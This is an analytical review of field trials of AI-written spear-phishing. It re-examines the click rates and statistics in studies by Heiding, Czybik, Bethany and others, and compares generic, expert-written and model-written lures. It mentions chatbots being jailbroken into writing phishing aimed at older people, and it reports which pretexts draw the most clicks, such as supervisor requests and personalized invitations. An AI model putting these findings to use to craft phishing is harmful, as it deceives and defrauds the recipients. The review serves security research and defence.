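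KSL's figures would fit an earlier pilot study from the same university. *Assessing AI vs Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (Francia, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) compared text messages by GPT-4 with messages by 99 students who had learned about phishing in class. The students were not experienced attackers and had 15 minutes to write up to four messages each. About 25 volunteers each ranked 12 messages written for them, six by GPT-4 and six by students, and marked the point above which a message would have deceived them. They also guessed which ones were AI-generated. If KSL's figures do come from this pilot, the gap between 28% and 21% is about 10 messages out of 150 of each kind.

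KSL also reports that messages mentioning a coworker are 2.3 times more likely to be clicked on than messages from a generic organization. The closest figure in the 2026 survey is an odds ratio of 2.29 between Level 4 and Level 1, but those levels differ in amount of detail, not in sender, and an odds ratio of 2.29 doesn't mean 2.29 times as likely. Participants said they would open 47.3% of the emails in which a named person mentioned a coworker, about 1.5 times the 31.0% for emails from a department. The emails had no working links, so the survey did not measure clicks.

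## The 101-person trial against expert human writers

The 180 workers in Francia and colleagues' survey knew that every email was simulated phishing, and they only said what they would do. A click-through trial records what people do when they receive a message in their own inbox without knowing it is a test. Heiding and colleagues ran such a trial in 2024 to compare emails written by a language model with one written by human experts.

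### What a click measures

In a click-through trial, researchers randomly assign people to groups, send each group a different kind of message and use individual links to record who clicks. The method depends on deception because recipients must not know about the test in advance. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues had ethical concerns about this, so they collected ratings of suspiciousness instead.

A click is only an early step in an attack. If Nadia Brandt opens the link in a message about her talk, she might then notice the odd web address and close the page, enter her password, or alert the archive's IT staff. Each outcome counts as one click. If she reports the message without opening the link, she counts the same as someone who never saw it. The 2005 Indiana experiment counted valid passwords, but Heiding and colleagues counted clicks, and their links led to a harmless survey page. They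 also found no credible estimate of the conversion rate, the share of clicks that end in a gain for the attacker.

Many employers send simulated phishing to their own staff, and CREST Research's *Phishing your staff* reports that 88% of organizations measure click rates in these exercises. Pistachio, a company that analyses such exercises, argued in September 2026 that clicks alone are misleading. Its analysis covered 123,692 users at 648 organizations over one year, according to Help Net Security's *Companies may be measuring phishing resilience the wrong way* (2026). Townsend's *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing* (2026) gives a total of 2.47 million simulated attacks for what is probably the same analysis, which would be about 20 per user.

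Between the sixth and twelfth months of a training program, clicks fell by 27% and leaks of login details fell by 41%. The share of clicks that ended in a leak therefore fell by about a fifth, a change that the click rate does not measure. Reports also fell, by 19%, so the number of reports per click rose only because clicks fell faster. Some of the employees differed between stages, so these changes do not track individuals.

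A researcher at Fortra, another security company, defends the click rate in Help Net Security's *The best-funded companies open the most phishing attachments* (2026). A single click can install malware even if no one enters a password, and staff who report too much can swamp the security team with false alarms. Clicking and reporting can also occur together. In Fortra's data from 13.9 million simulated messages, defense employees reported close to a quarter of their messages and clicked on 13%.

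Phishing rates also depend on whether they count messages or people. In Pistachio's data, 41% of construction employees clicked at least once during the year, and 16% gave away login details at least once. Someone who clicks on one message in 40 has a 40% chance of clicking at least once in 20 messages (1 − 0.975²⁰), so a yearly rate of 41% per person can correspond to a rate under 3% per message.

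Published phishing rates differ widely. Verizon's 2026 breach report, as quoted in Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026), gives a median click rate of 1.4% for simulated phishing emails. KnowBe4's *2026 Phishing by Industry Benchmarking Report* (2026) classes 33.2% of employees as likely to engage with a malicious email before training. The two companies count different things in different workforces, so differences in the lures explain only part of the gap.

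Still, the lure clearly matters. BetaNews' *Domain spoofing used in 90 percent of top phishing attacks* summarizes KnowBe4 data in which the two most-clicked subject lines both contained the name of the recipient's company, and all of the top ten concerned internal matters. In Pistachio's data, clicks rose during the first six months, by which time employees were receiving more tests and half the tests were hard. A tester can raise or lower the click rate by choosing a different lure, so a rate is informative mainly when compared with the rate for another lure sent to similar people.

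### The participants and the four emails

Heiding and colleagues recruited volunteers through university mailing lists and flyers on and around campuses, offering a $5 gift card or a donation to charity. On the sign-up form, they told volunteers to expect targeted marketing emails based on the affiliation and field they gave, but did not mention phishing or click tracking. A university review board had approved this deception, and the researchers fully debriefed the participants afterwards.

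After the researchers removed three duplicate sign-ups, 101 people remained. About half worked or studied in technology, computer science, life sciences or healthcare. The researchers used a spreadsheet function to assign all 101 at random to four groups.

The control group received an adapted spam email advertising a paid research workshop. The human-expert group received an invitation to join a research project, supposedly from a researcher at a well-known university. The experts who wrote it were the researchers themselves. One of them, Arun Vishwanath, had published the V-Triad, a set of rules for making a deceptive message credible and relevant to its recipient.

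In the automated group, GPT-4o researched each person and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, wrote each of them a separate email. The researchers had tried several models and chose Claude because they judged its emails the most credible and relevant. They did not compare models by clicks because 101 participants were too few.

The last group received emails from the same system with a human in the loop, meaning that two of the researchers could correct the profile or the text before an email went out. They changed the text of 48% of the emails, and three quarters of those changes were minor, such as replacing a word or two.

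Nobody edited the individual emails in the automated group, but the researchers had written Claude's instructions, spent considerable effort refining them, and included the same principles of persuasion that they used in their own email. So the trial compared experts who wrote an email with experts who instructed a model to write one. It did not test whether an attacker without their knowledge would get equally good emails from Claude.

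### What "on par" can mean with 26 people

Heiding and colleagues give the group sizes inconsistently. In one passage of the journal version they count 25 fully automated emails and 26 with a human in the loop. They also put the expert group at 25 people in one place and 24 in another.

The click rates show which group sizes are correct. The rates were 11.5% for the control group, 54.2% for the expert group, 53.8% for the automated group and 56.0% for the human-in-the-loop group. The automated group's rate fits 14 clicks from 26 people. It cannot come from a group of 25, where 13 clicks would be 52% and 14 would be 56%. The other rates fit 3 of 26 for the control group, 13 of 24 for the expert group and 14 of 25 for the human-in-the-loop group, which brings the total to 101 people.

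| Group | Email | Clicked | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Adapted spam, same for everyone | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4–29% |
| Human expert | Researchers' email, same for everyone | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35–72% |
| Automated | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one per person | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35–71% |
| Human in the loop | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, checked by researchers | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37–73% |

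Another 26 volunteers would probably not have produced exactly 14 clicks. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true rate about 95% of the time. The simplest formula works badly for small groups. For the control group it gives a range from −1% to 24%, though a click rate cannot be negative. Heiding and colleagues used the Wilson interval, which avoids this problem. For a click rate p among n people, its two ends are

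(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For the automated group, p = 14/26 = 0.538 and n = 26. The formula becomes (0.612 ± 0.205)/1.148, which is 0.534 ± 0.179, or 35% to 71%.

Heiding and colleagues describe the automated emails as performing "on par" with those of human experts. The two rates are nearly identical, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 26 percentage points in favour of the experts to 26 in favour of the model, so the model could still be much better or much worse than the experts. Narrowing that range to 10 points either way would have required about 190 people per group.

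The researchers planned for 100 to 125 participants because they expected a large effect. That is enough to show that a good lure beats a poor one. But with about 25 people per group, a trial is likely to detect a difference between two good lures only if the difference is around 35 percentage points or more, so failing to find a smaller difference is weak evidence that none exists.

Comparing the two AI groups is even less informative, because their emails were so similar. The researchers merged the two sets of emails for a later detection test because they considered the human changes minor. Across both groups, 28 of 51 people clicked (55%, with an interval of 41% to 68%).

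The advantage over the control email is much better established. The gap between 3 of 26 and 14 of 26 would be very unlikely if the two emails were equally effective (p ≈ 0.003 by Fisher's exact test), though the 95% interval for its size is wide, at 17 to 61 percentage points. The ratio of click rates is even less stable because the control group had only three clicks. One more would have lowered the ratio from 4.7 to 3.5, and one fewer would have raised it to 7.

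### Why participants clicked

As soon as participants opened the link, they saw questions about why they had done so and whether anything had seemed suspicious. Those who didn't open it received similar questions about a week later. About 40% of the answers in the two AI groups mentioned personalization as a reason for trusting the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group and none in the control group. One participant said the email contained relevant information about their research.

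Across the whole trial, the sender was the most common reason for suspicion. Participants trusted the presentation (the writing and layout) of the AI-written emails as much as that of the expert-written email.

These answers suggest that participants noticed the personal detail, but they don't show that it caused the clicks. If it had, the automated emails might have drawn more clicks than the expert email, which drew as many with much less detail. People may not know why they opened a link, and those who answered a week later had to rely on memory. The researchers sorted the answers into categories through discussion and did not check whether independent readers would have sorted them the same way, a limitation they acknowledge. With around 25 people in a group, the difference between 20% and 40% is only about five answers.

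### What else differed between the groups

The volunteers had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails, so a message about their own research was roughly what they expected. People who answer a flyer for a research study may also be unusually open to an invitation to join one. Nadia, who hasn't signed up for anything, would have less reason to trust such a message. The volunteers' expectations and openness probably raised click rates in all groups. They may also have widened the gap with the control email, since an email about a person's own field looks more like targeted marketing than a notice addressed to "researchers" does.

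The control email differed from the others in more than personal detail. The version printed in Heiding and colleagues' preprint offers a place in a workshop for $320, while the expert email and the example of an AI-written one invite the recipient to take part in research, with no fee. Some people may have ignored the control email simply because of the price. It also gives a starting date of February 1, 2024, while the other two examples have application deadlines in November 2024. If the researchers sent the control email as printed, it advertised a workshop that had begun months earlier.

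Other changes made the control email stronger than typical generic phishing. The researchers started from real spam, but email services sometimes blocked it, so they revised the text until it was accepted. The revised email also suited a university audience. They had expected fewer than 5% of the control group to click, and 12% did. That was only three clicks, and the confidence interval starts at 4%, so the result does not contradict their expectation.

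The control and expert groups also each received a single text. The Wilson intervals account for variation between volunteers but not between emails. A different expert email might have produced a rate of 30% or 70% with the same people. The automated group received 26 different emails, so its result depends less on any one of them. The AI-written emails also contained more personal detail, so the trial does not isolate the effect of the writer's skill.

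A formatting error makes the expert result even harder to interpret. In 11 of the 24 expert emails, the link extended over the remaining 25 words of the message instead of ending after a short phrase. Eight of the 11 people who received these emails clicked (73%, rounded down to 72% in the paper), compared with five of the 13 who received the email as intended (38%).

Heiding and colleagues compare the 72% with the 54% for the whole expert group and note that the difference is not statistically significant. The whole group includes the 11 affected people, so a more direct comparison is between their 73% and the 38% (5 of 13) for the rest of the group. That difference is not significant either (p ≈ 0.12), and the confidence interval for the 38% runs from 18% to 64%. The error may have made the link more noticeable or easier to open by accident, or it may have had no effect.

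Thirteen people are too few to tell whether the error raised the number of clicks or the difference was due to chance. If the error did raise it, the intended expert email was weaker than it appears, the automated emails outperformed it by about 15 points, and "on par" understates the model's performance. If the difference was due to chance, 54% remains the best estimate for the expert email.

Some participants may never have read their email. The preprint reports that only 60 of the 101 were active after signing up, meaning that they clicked or claimed their reward within a week. Heiding and colleagues suggest that the true click rates could therefore be higher. Excluding the inactive people would raise the overall rate from 44% (44 of 101) to 73% (44 of 60), but this would overcorrect, because everyone who clicked counts as active, while someone who read the email, recognized it as phishing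 and forgot to claim the $5 counts as inactive. The rates in the table, based on everyone who was sent an email, are safer to use.

### The same team's study of 2023

Heiding and colleagues present their results as a large improvement on the previous year, comparing them with *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023), a study of 112 people at Harvard. Recruitment was similar, with flyers, mailing lists, a $5 gift card and a promise of targeted marketing emails. But every email in the 2023 study offered the same $25 Starbucks gift card, so none was tailored to an individual's work or interests.

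The control group received an existing phishing email aimed at Starbucks customers. The second group received an email written by GPT-4, and the third received one that the researchers wrote using the V-Triad. The fourth received GPT-4's email after the researchers had improved it using the V-Triad. A footer in each email stated that it was part of a study and did not come from Starbucks, though only one participant mentioned noticing it. Anyone who did not click received the same email again three days later.

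Heiding and colleagues reported each result as a range. The lower figure counts everyone, and the higher one leaves out people who neither clicked nor answered the follow-up survey. Only 77 of the 112 participants answered the survey. The following year, *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* (Heiding, Schneier and Vishwanath, 2024), published in the *Harvard Business Review*, gave only the midpoints of these ranges.

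| 2023 email | Clicked, all participants | Clicked, active participants | *Harvard Business Review* figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing phishing email | 19% | 28% | not given |
| GPT-4 | 30% | 44% | 37% |
| Researchers with V-Triad | 69% | 79% | 74% |
| GPT-4 and V-Triad | 43% | 81% | 62% |

The midpoints do not describe any real group of people, and they obscure how much the combined method's result depends on which participants are counted. Among all participants, GPT-4 with expert help did much worse than the experts alone, at 43% against 69%. Among active participants, it did slightly better, at 81% against 79%. The ranges are not confidence intervals, and sampling error would widen them.

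Two other figures from the team do not fit the table. The economic section of the 2023 study uses a 66% success rate for the expert method, which is below the range reported in the same paper. The magazine article states that 60% of participants "fell victim" to AI-automated phishing. The nearest figure in the 2023 results is 62%, but that is for emails that experts had helped improve. The emails GPT-4 wrote alone had a rate of 37%, even by the article's own count.

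The 2023 study shows how much the text and design of a lure can matter. All four groups received a link to a Starbucks gift card, with the same subject line and supposed sender, but the share who clicked ranged from 19% to 69%.

The trial is less useful for measuring how fast models improved. The rate for fully AI-written emails rose from 30% in 2023 to 54% in 2024, counting all participants both times. But in 2023, GPT-4 received a one-sentence request and no information about individuals, and its email did not name the university. In 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet received a long, carefully refined set of instructions and a profile of each recipient. The offer also changed, from a free coffee card to a research project. Any of these differences could account for part of the rise.

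In the journal version, Heiding and colleagues also compare the 88% of profiles that were accurate in 2024 with the 25% of AI output that received the top quality rating in 2023. The 25% refers to email text, since the 2023 study did no automated reconnaissance. The comparable 2024 figure for emails is 71%, and the researchers assigned those ratings themselves.

They also drew a straight line through the two years' results and projected that models would soon outperform human experts. Any two points lie on a straight line, so the fit is no evidence that the trend would continue. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, but the trial did not measure how that affects click rates.

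### How the 54% figure spread

In the preprint's abstract, Heiding and colleagues give the click rates of all four groups and the total number of participants, but not the size of each group. They describe the automated emails as "350% better than the control group", since 54% is 4.5 times 12%. They repeat the four rates in the abstract of the journal version. They don't mention in either abstract that the control group's 12% was three people, or that the volunteers expected targeted emails.

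VPNCentral's *2026 Spam and Phishing Report Reveals AI Surge and QR Code Quishing* gives 54% as the click-through rate for AI-written emails in general, "four times higher than human ones". The article attributes these numbers to a spam and phishing report, but they match the trial's so closely that they almost certainly come from its small sample.

The claim that AI emails work four times better than human ones also changes the trial's comparison. The 12% came from adapted spam, which differed from the AI-written emails in its offer and its lack of personal detail as well as its authorship. The gap therefore doesn't show that the model is the better writer. The email written by human experts achieved 54%, the same as the AI-written emails, though the trial was too small to rule out a large difference in either direction.

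The 54% click rate is also a poor forecast of what would happen in a workplace. For an employer with 1,000 staff, it would mean 540 clicks, while Verizon's median for simulated phishing emails would mean 14. Most of those simulated emails were not tailored to individuals, which explains part of the gap. But the trial's volunteers also clicked on the generic control email about eight times as often as Verizon's median, which suggests that they were easier to persuade than employees who had not volunteered.

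## The 7,700-person university trial, and why its click rates are lower

Czybik and colleagues tested automated spear-phishing on employees at the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany who had not signed up for a study. They presented the trial at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2026. Staff clicked on about 10% of the automated emails, while the volunteers in the trial by Heiding and colleagues clicked on 54%.

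### Who received which email

The researchers collected the 7,741 work addresses from public pages, as an attacker would. Only the 4,010 people with public information could receive a personalized email. The researchers split the other 3,731 at random between two generic emails.

From the 4,010, the researchers picked 100 people at random to receive an individual email from a human writer. From the remaining 3,910, they picked 600 at random, 200 from each of the three profile-length groups, to receive a generic email. The other 3,310 received an automated personalized email. The 600 are the fairest comparison for those 3,310 because chance alone decided who got which email.

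The researchers ran their small open models on their own hardware because they assumed an attacker would avoid online services such as ChatGPT to stay hidden. The university's privacy requirements also favored local hardware. The models had 3 billion to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and were much less capable than those in the volunteer trial.

The human writer, a senior researcher with expertise in phishing, used the same invented senders as the models. The researcher spent five minutes per target reading up to five websites and two minutes writing, for a total of 11 hours and 40 minutes across the 100 emails.

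A person wrote one of the two generic emails, a password reset, by adapting a message from the university's earlier phishing exercises to Nextcloud, its file-sharing service. The other was a survey about internal communication, which the researchers chose from three GPT-4o drafts because it suited employees in any job.

### Warned staff and an open door

The trial was part of the university's regular phishing awareness training. A week before the first email went out, all staff received a briefing with training material and instructions to delete suspicious emails and not open the links, even if they thought an email was part of the exercise. The briefing did not include the dates of the exercise. The researchers then sent the emails over two weeks, during working hours. Anyone who clicked saw a page explaining the exercise.

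The university's administration and staff council required the briefing. Staff could not opt out. Clicks stayed anonymous, so the researchers could not check whether, for example, administrators clicked more often than scientists.

The university also whitelisted the sending server, so its spam filter let the emails through. The trial therefore measured how people react to emails that reach them, not how many such emails a filter would stop.

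The "7,700 participants" in the study's summary are email addresses, and the researchers could confirm delivery of only 6,929 emails. The delivery rate was 96% for the automated personalized emails, 89% for the password reset and 80% for the survey. Dead addresses are unlikely to explain the gap between the two generic emails, because chance decided who received which. Czybik and colleagues do not explain the gap.

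### Checking the click rates

The published click rates use different denominators. The 10.0% for automated emails is 330 clicks out of 3,310 emails sent, while the 3.7% and 4.1% for the two generic emails are clicks out of emails delivered. Dividing by the 3,177 automated emails delivered gives 10.4%. The table uses delivered emails throughout and separates staff with and without public information.

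| Email | Staff with public information | Staff without | All staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated, personalized | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) | not sent | 10.4% |
| Researcher's, personalized | 24 of 99 (24.2%) | not sent | 24.2% |
| Generic survey (GPT-4o) | 18 of 264 (6.8%) | 47 of 1,471 (3.2%) | 3.7% |
| Generic password reset | 14 of 283 (4.9%) | 65 of 1,635 (4.0%) | 4.1% |
| Both generic emails | 32 of 547 (5.9%) | 112 of 3,106 (3.6%) | 3.9% |

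Czybik and colleagues report 6.0% and 4.7% for the generic emails to staff with public information, while the table shows 6.8% and 4.9%. Their figures are again percentages of the emails sent.

The researcher's emails did best, but only 99 people received one. Of those, 24 clicked (24%, 95% Wilson interval 17–34%), which is 2.3 times the models' click rate of 10.4% (95% confidence interval for the ratio 1.6–3.4). The researcher and the models had the same kind of recipients, the same invented senders and the same limited set of web pages, so the gap shows how much more a skilled person got out of the same material. However, one person wrote all 100 emails, and another expert might have done better or worse.

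People who clicked could fill in a short survey, but only 19 of 498 did. The 11 who had received an automated personalized email rated its plausibility at 4.1 out of 6 on average. All 11 had clicked, so their ratings don't show why nine in ten recipients did not. The two tables of survey results also give different numbers of answers from recipients of the researcher's emails.

### Does personalization almost triple clicks?

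Czybik and colleagues state in their abstract that automated spear-phishing "almost triples" the click rate, and in the paper they give a factor of 2.74. This is the click rate for all personalized emails, including the researcher's, divided by the rate for all generic ones (10.8% by 3.9%). Without the researcher's emails, the factor is 2.6.

Even 2.6 is too high, because it compares different groups of people. Staff without public information received 85% of the delivered generic emails and none of the personalized ones. They clicked on 3.6% of the generic emails, compared with 5.9% for staff with public information, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.01). Some staff without public information may rarely use their university accounts, though the researchers had no data to test this.

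Among staff with public information, 10.4% clicked on an automated personalized email and 5.9% on a generic one. Personalization multiplied the click rate by about 1.8, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.2 to 2.5. The 2.74 ratio is above that range. Personalizing 1,000 emails produced about 45 extra clicks, and a comparison with all generic emails overstates this gain as 64. Almost all of the gain came from people with thin or medium profiles.

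When discussing cost, Czybik and colleagues describe the 2.74 as the gain "for users with public information", but in their results the gain for those users is 1.8.

The gain is still unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.001), but its size depends on the generic email. The automated emails did 2.1 times as well as the password reset and 1.5 times as well as the survey, though the confidence interval for the survey comparison (0.96–2.4) just includes no difference. Czybik and colleagues write that the effect is consistent whether a human or a model wrote the generic email. The data for all staff support this, but among staff with public information the survey received only 18 clicks, too few to confirm it.

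The password reset may also have been an unusually weak baseline. It closely resembled emails from the university's 2024 exercises, so staff may have learned the pattern. If they had, the factor of 1.5 would be a better estimate of what personalization adds to an unfamiliar generic lure. But the trial included only one email of each kind, so other differences between the emails could matter as much.

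### The two main trials side by side

| | Heiding and colleagues | Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 101 volunteers recruited around universities | Staff at 7,741 addresses of one German university |
| What recipients expected | Targeted marketing emails | A phishing exercise at some point |
| Spam filter | Ordinary filters | Sender on the whitelist |
| Starting facts | Name, affiliation and field | Work email address |
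| Research | Agent searched until it had enough | One search, first five results |
| Models | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.2, DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 |
| Human comparison | One expert email for the whole group | An individual email for each person, seven minutes each |
| Clicks on generic email | 12% | 5.9% (staff with public information) |
| Clicks on human-written email | 54% | 24% |
| Clicks on automated email | 54% | 10.4% |

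The automated emails drew 5.2 times as many clicks per recipient in the volunteer trial as in Braunschweig. Wary recipients would click less on every email, while a weak model would lower clicks only on the emails it wrote. Comparing click rates on the generic and human-written emails across the two trials therefore gives a rough idea of how much the recipients contributed to the gap.

The volunteers clicked about twice as often as the Braunschweig staff on generic emails (12% compared with 5.9%) and 2.2 times as often on human-written ones (54% compared with 24%). If the staff had clicked twice as often on everything, their click rate on the automated emails would have been about 21%, still far below the volunteers' 54%. The remaining factor of about 2.6 must come from something that affected the automated emails in particular.

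This split is only approximate, because the volunteers' rate for generic emails is based on three clicks and the human-written emails differed in more than their audience. Still, it suggests that neither the recipients nor the models explain the whole gap.

Neither team varied what recipients expected. Czybik and colleagues argue that the warning lowered clicks, citing a field experiment by Baillon and colleagues (2019) in which people who had received no warning clicked more often. That experiment supports the direction of the effect but doesn't show how large it was in Braunschweig.

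Volunteers who are waiting for an email are also more likely to open it. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) analyses 192,840 simulated phishing emails that an institution sent to 19,341 employees, a fifth of them faculty, between 2016 and 2020. Employees opened only 35% of the emails for which the system tracked opening. If the Braunschweig staff opened theirs at the same rate, the 10.4% who clicked on automated emails would be about 30% of those who opened one. This is only an illustration, because neither the Braunschweig team nor the team that tested volunteers reported how many recipients opened their emails. Open tracking also usually misses some readers because many mail programs block it.

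The Braunschweig staff may be unusually cautious. Phishing exercises are routine there, and staff clicked on about 6% of the emails in the two exercises of 2024. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* reports an average of 12.5% across 17 campaigns, almost the same as the volunteers' 12% for the control email, though the lures differed. Czybik and colleagues also summarize a study by Weinz and colleagues (2025), in which click rates for AI-written phishing that was not personalized exceeded 30% in some organizations, particularly smaller ones.

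Some people are also much more likely to click than others. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, employees who had clicked in one campaign clicked in the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% of the time for those who had not. A call for volunteers could attract more of these people, though neither team could test this. Czybik and colleagues had no demographic data and cite De Bona and Paci (2020), who found no clear relationship between demographics and susceptibility. That finding would not rule out a difference between workplaces that train their staff and those that don't.

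**Spam filters.** The whitelist kept the filter from flagging any of the Braunschweig emails, while Heiding and colleagues had no such exemption. That difference would narrow the gap in click rates, so it can't explain the gap. In a separate test, the university's filter caught almost none of the emails, so the whitelist probably made little difference.

**Model strength** is the most plausible explanation for the part of the gap that affected only the automated emails. The researcher's emails show that the web pages contained enough information for a much better message than the small models wrote. But neither team compared click rates for emails from a weak model and a strong one, and Czybik and colleagues' side trial with ChatGPT did not measure clicks.

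The researcher in Braunschweig, like the models, began with only an address and still reached 24%, so a poor starting point cannot by itself explain why the models did so badly. Starting with so little may have hurt the models more than the researcher, because a human can more easily tell which of two people on a web page is the right one. Neither team varied the starting facts.

In the volunteer trial the model matched the human experts, but in Braunschweig the models drew less than half as many clicks as the researcher. This may be partly because the Braunschweig researcher tailored each email, while the experts in the volunteer trial did not. If they had, they might have beaten the model.

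Odds (clicks divided by non-clicks) allow a comparison of the human advantage in the two trials, because a 54% click rate cannot grow 2.3-fold. In Braunschweig, the odds of a click were 0.32 for the researcher's emails (24 clicks against 75 non-clicks) and 0.116 for the models' emails, a ratio of about 2.8. In the volunteer trial, the odds for the automated emails were 1.17 (14 clicks against 12 non-clicks). With the same human advantage, the expert emails would have had odds of 3.2, or a click rate of 76%. Their actual click rate was 54%, and the top of its interval is 72%. The human advantage was therefore probably smaller in the volunteer trial, which could be because the model was stronger or the expert email was less tailored.

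Czybik and colleagues directly compared personalized with generic emails, a human writer with models, and thin profiles with rich ones. Heiding and colleagues directly compared four kinds of email. The other factors in the table above differed only between the trials, and several differed at once, so how much each contributes to the gap in click rates is conjecture.

### Why the researchers call 10% a lower bound

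Czybik and colleagues argue that their click rates are a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. They note that they used small models, chosen after brief comparisons instead of a search for the best ones, that their web search was limited, and that staff received a warning and regular training.

Each of these points is reasonable for an attack on the same university, and together they make it likely that a better model and no warning would produce a higher click rate. But they don't establish a lower bound for other employers, and the researchers say their results don't easily extrapolate to other institutions. The setting also helped the attacker, because universities publish a lot about their staff and conference invitations are normal in academic email.

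They also call the researcher's 24% an upper bound on what more advanced models might achieve. It is a useful benchmark, but not an upper bound. The researcher had seven minutes per person, while the two researchers playing attackers in the other trial spent about 34 minutes on each target. A model that reads faster could consult far more than five pages in the same time, and the interval for the researcher's rate reaches 34%.

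### An experiment that would separate the factors

A trial could vary several factors at once if it randomized each one separately. Suppose an employer agreed to vary whether staff receive a warning, whether a small open model or a current frontier model does the work, and whether the system starts with an address alone or also with the person's name and job. Each employee would receive one email under one of the eight possible combinations. To measure the effect of the model, the researchers would compare everyone who received a frontier model's email with everyone who received a small model's, and the other two factors would balance out between the two groups.

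The number of people each side of a comparison needs is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two click rates. The 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. For a rise from 10% to 15%, n is 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025, or about 680. Both sides together need about 1,360 people, or 170 in each combination, and the same people serve for all three comparisons. Detecting a rise from 10% to 12% would take about 7,700 people, as many as the whole Braunschweig trial.

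Testing whether the factors depend on each other would take more people. For example, a name and job title might help a frontier model much more than a small one. Detecting such a difference between two effects takes about four times as many people as detecting a single effect of the same size.

The trial would also need a generic email and one that a person had tailored to each recipient, so that the automated emails could be compared with the same baselines in every condition. Warned staff would talk to their colleagues, so it would be safer to warn everyone in a department or no one, which again raises the number of people needed. Researchers cannot randomly assign employees to be volunteers, but they could send the same emails to volunteers and employees at one university and compare the click rates.

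### No field trial found with a 2026 model

The models in both trials date from 2024 or early 2025. A limited search in October 2026 found no field trial of personalized phishing that used a frontier model released that year. Francia and colleagues and Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues sent nothing to real inboxes in their recent studies. Francia and colleagues call the Braunschweig trial the closest operational comparison to their survey. They decided against a field experiment because it would have meant sending highly personalized deceptive messages to real workplaces.

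Most frontier models run on their developers' servers, so an employer hosting a trial of one would have to let an outside company process details about its staff, as well as let researchers deceive them. The Braunschweig team avoided the outside processing by running small models locally.

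## Trials on older people, on colleagues and by text, chat and voice

In the trials by Heiding and colleagues and by Czybik and colleagues, people around universities received one email from a stranger. Other researchers have changed the apparent sender, the recipients or the channel. Most did not tailor messages to individuals, and several measured outcomes other than clicks.

### Emails that seem to come from a colleague

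Lateral phishing comes, or appears to come, from inside the recipient's organization. Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, tested it on 9,129 employees of a large US public university, about a third of them in student jobs.

GPT-4 and a communications professional each wrote three emails: a supervisor's request for information about professional development, an events office's invitation to reserve solar eclipse glasses, and an offer of remote work from an employee the recipient did not know. Each person received one of the six emails, which bypassed the spam filter and linked to a page where recipients could enter their login details. All six were templates to which the university's phishing software could add names, and nobody researched the recipients.

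| Apparent sender | Clicked, GPT-4's email | Clicked, professional's email | Entered data, GPT-4 | Entered data, professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 318 of 1,490 (21.3%) | 334 of 1,541 (21.7%) | 11.1% | 10.6% |
| Events office | 153 of 1,479 (10.3%) | 106 of 1,591 (6.7%) | 4.2% | 2.5% |
| Unknown employee | 73 of 1,508 (4.8%) | 68 of 1,520 (4.5%) | 0.9% | 1.2% |
| All | 544 of 4,477 (12.2%) | 508 of 4,652 (10.9%) | 5.4% | 4.8% |

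Bethany and colleagues mark the overall difference in clicks as statistically significant, but their t-value of 1.84 gives p ≈ 0.07 in a two-sided test. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.1 percentage points in the professional's favor to 2.5 in GPT-4's. The whole gap comes from the eclipse email. Without it, 13.0% clicked on GPT-4's emails and 13.1% on the professional's.

This is better evidence than the 101-person trial that a model can match a human writer, because the sample is large enough to rule out a big difference. But it applies only to templates, and the researchers adjusted the professional's drafts to match GPT-4's in sender, subject, personalization and urgency, which probably made the results more similar.

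The pretext mattered far more than the author. The two supervisor emails together drew clicks from 21.5% of recipients, compared with 4.7% for the two job offers. Half of the people who clicked in the supervisor emails went on to enter data, compared with 23% for the job offers. Overall, the supervisor emails had a click rate 4.6 times as high, and the share of recipients who entered data was about ten times as high.

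Their click rate is close to the 24% that the researcher in Braunschweig achieved by studying each recipient, though the two workforces differ in many ways. Knowing who someone's boss is may help an attacker as much as a page of personal details. But Bethany and colleagues assumed that the attacker had already taken over an internal account, an advantage that an outsider writing to Nadia Brandt would not have.

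### Older volunteers

*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) cites FBI figures showing that Americans aged 60 and over reported losing nearly $4.9 billion to online fraud in 2024. The paper followed a test that Heiding and Lermen ran with the news agency Reuters. Reporters used five chatbots to create several dozen phishing emails and, according to MediaPost, picked the nine that seemed most likely to deceive people. The recipients were 108 volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California, who had agreed to take part in a behavioral study on emails.

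The email that Heiding and Lermen print has no personal detail except a blank for the recipient's name. Twelve people clicked, or 11% (95% Wilson interval 6–18%). Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam* gives the 11% figure. But each person received up to three emails, and the 12 clicks came from 268 emails, a rate of 4.5% per email, close to the 3.9% for the generic emails in Braunschweig.

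Emails from Meta AI drew 8 clicks out of 91, Grok's 3 out of 83 and Claude's 1 out of 22. ChatGPT's drew none out of 33 and DeepSeek's none out of 40. These counts are too small to rank the chatbots. Zero clicks out of 33, for example, is compatible with a true click rate of up to 10%.

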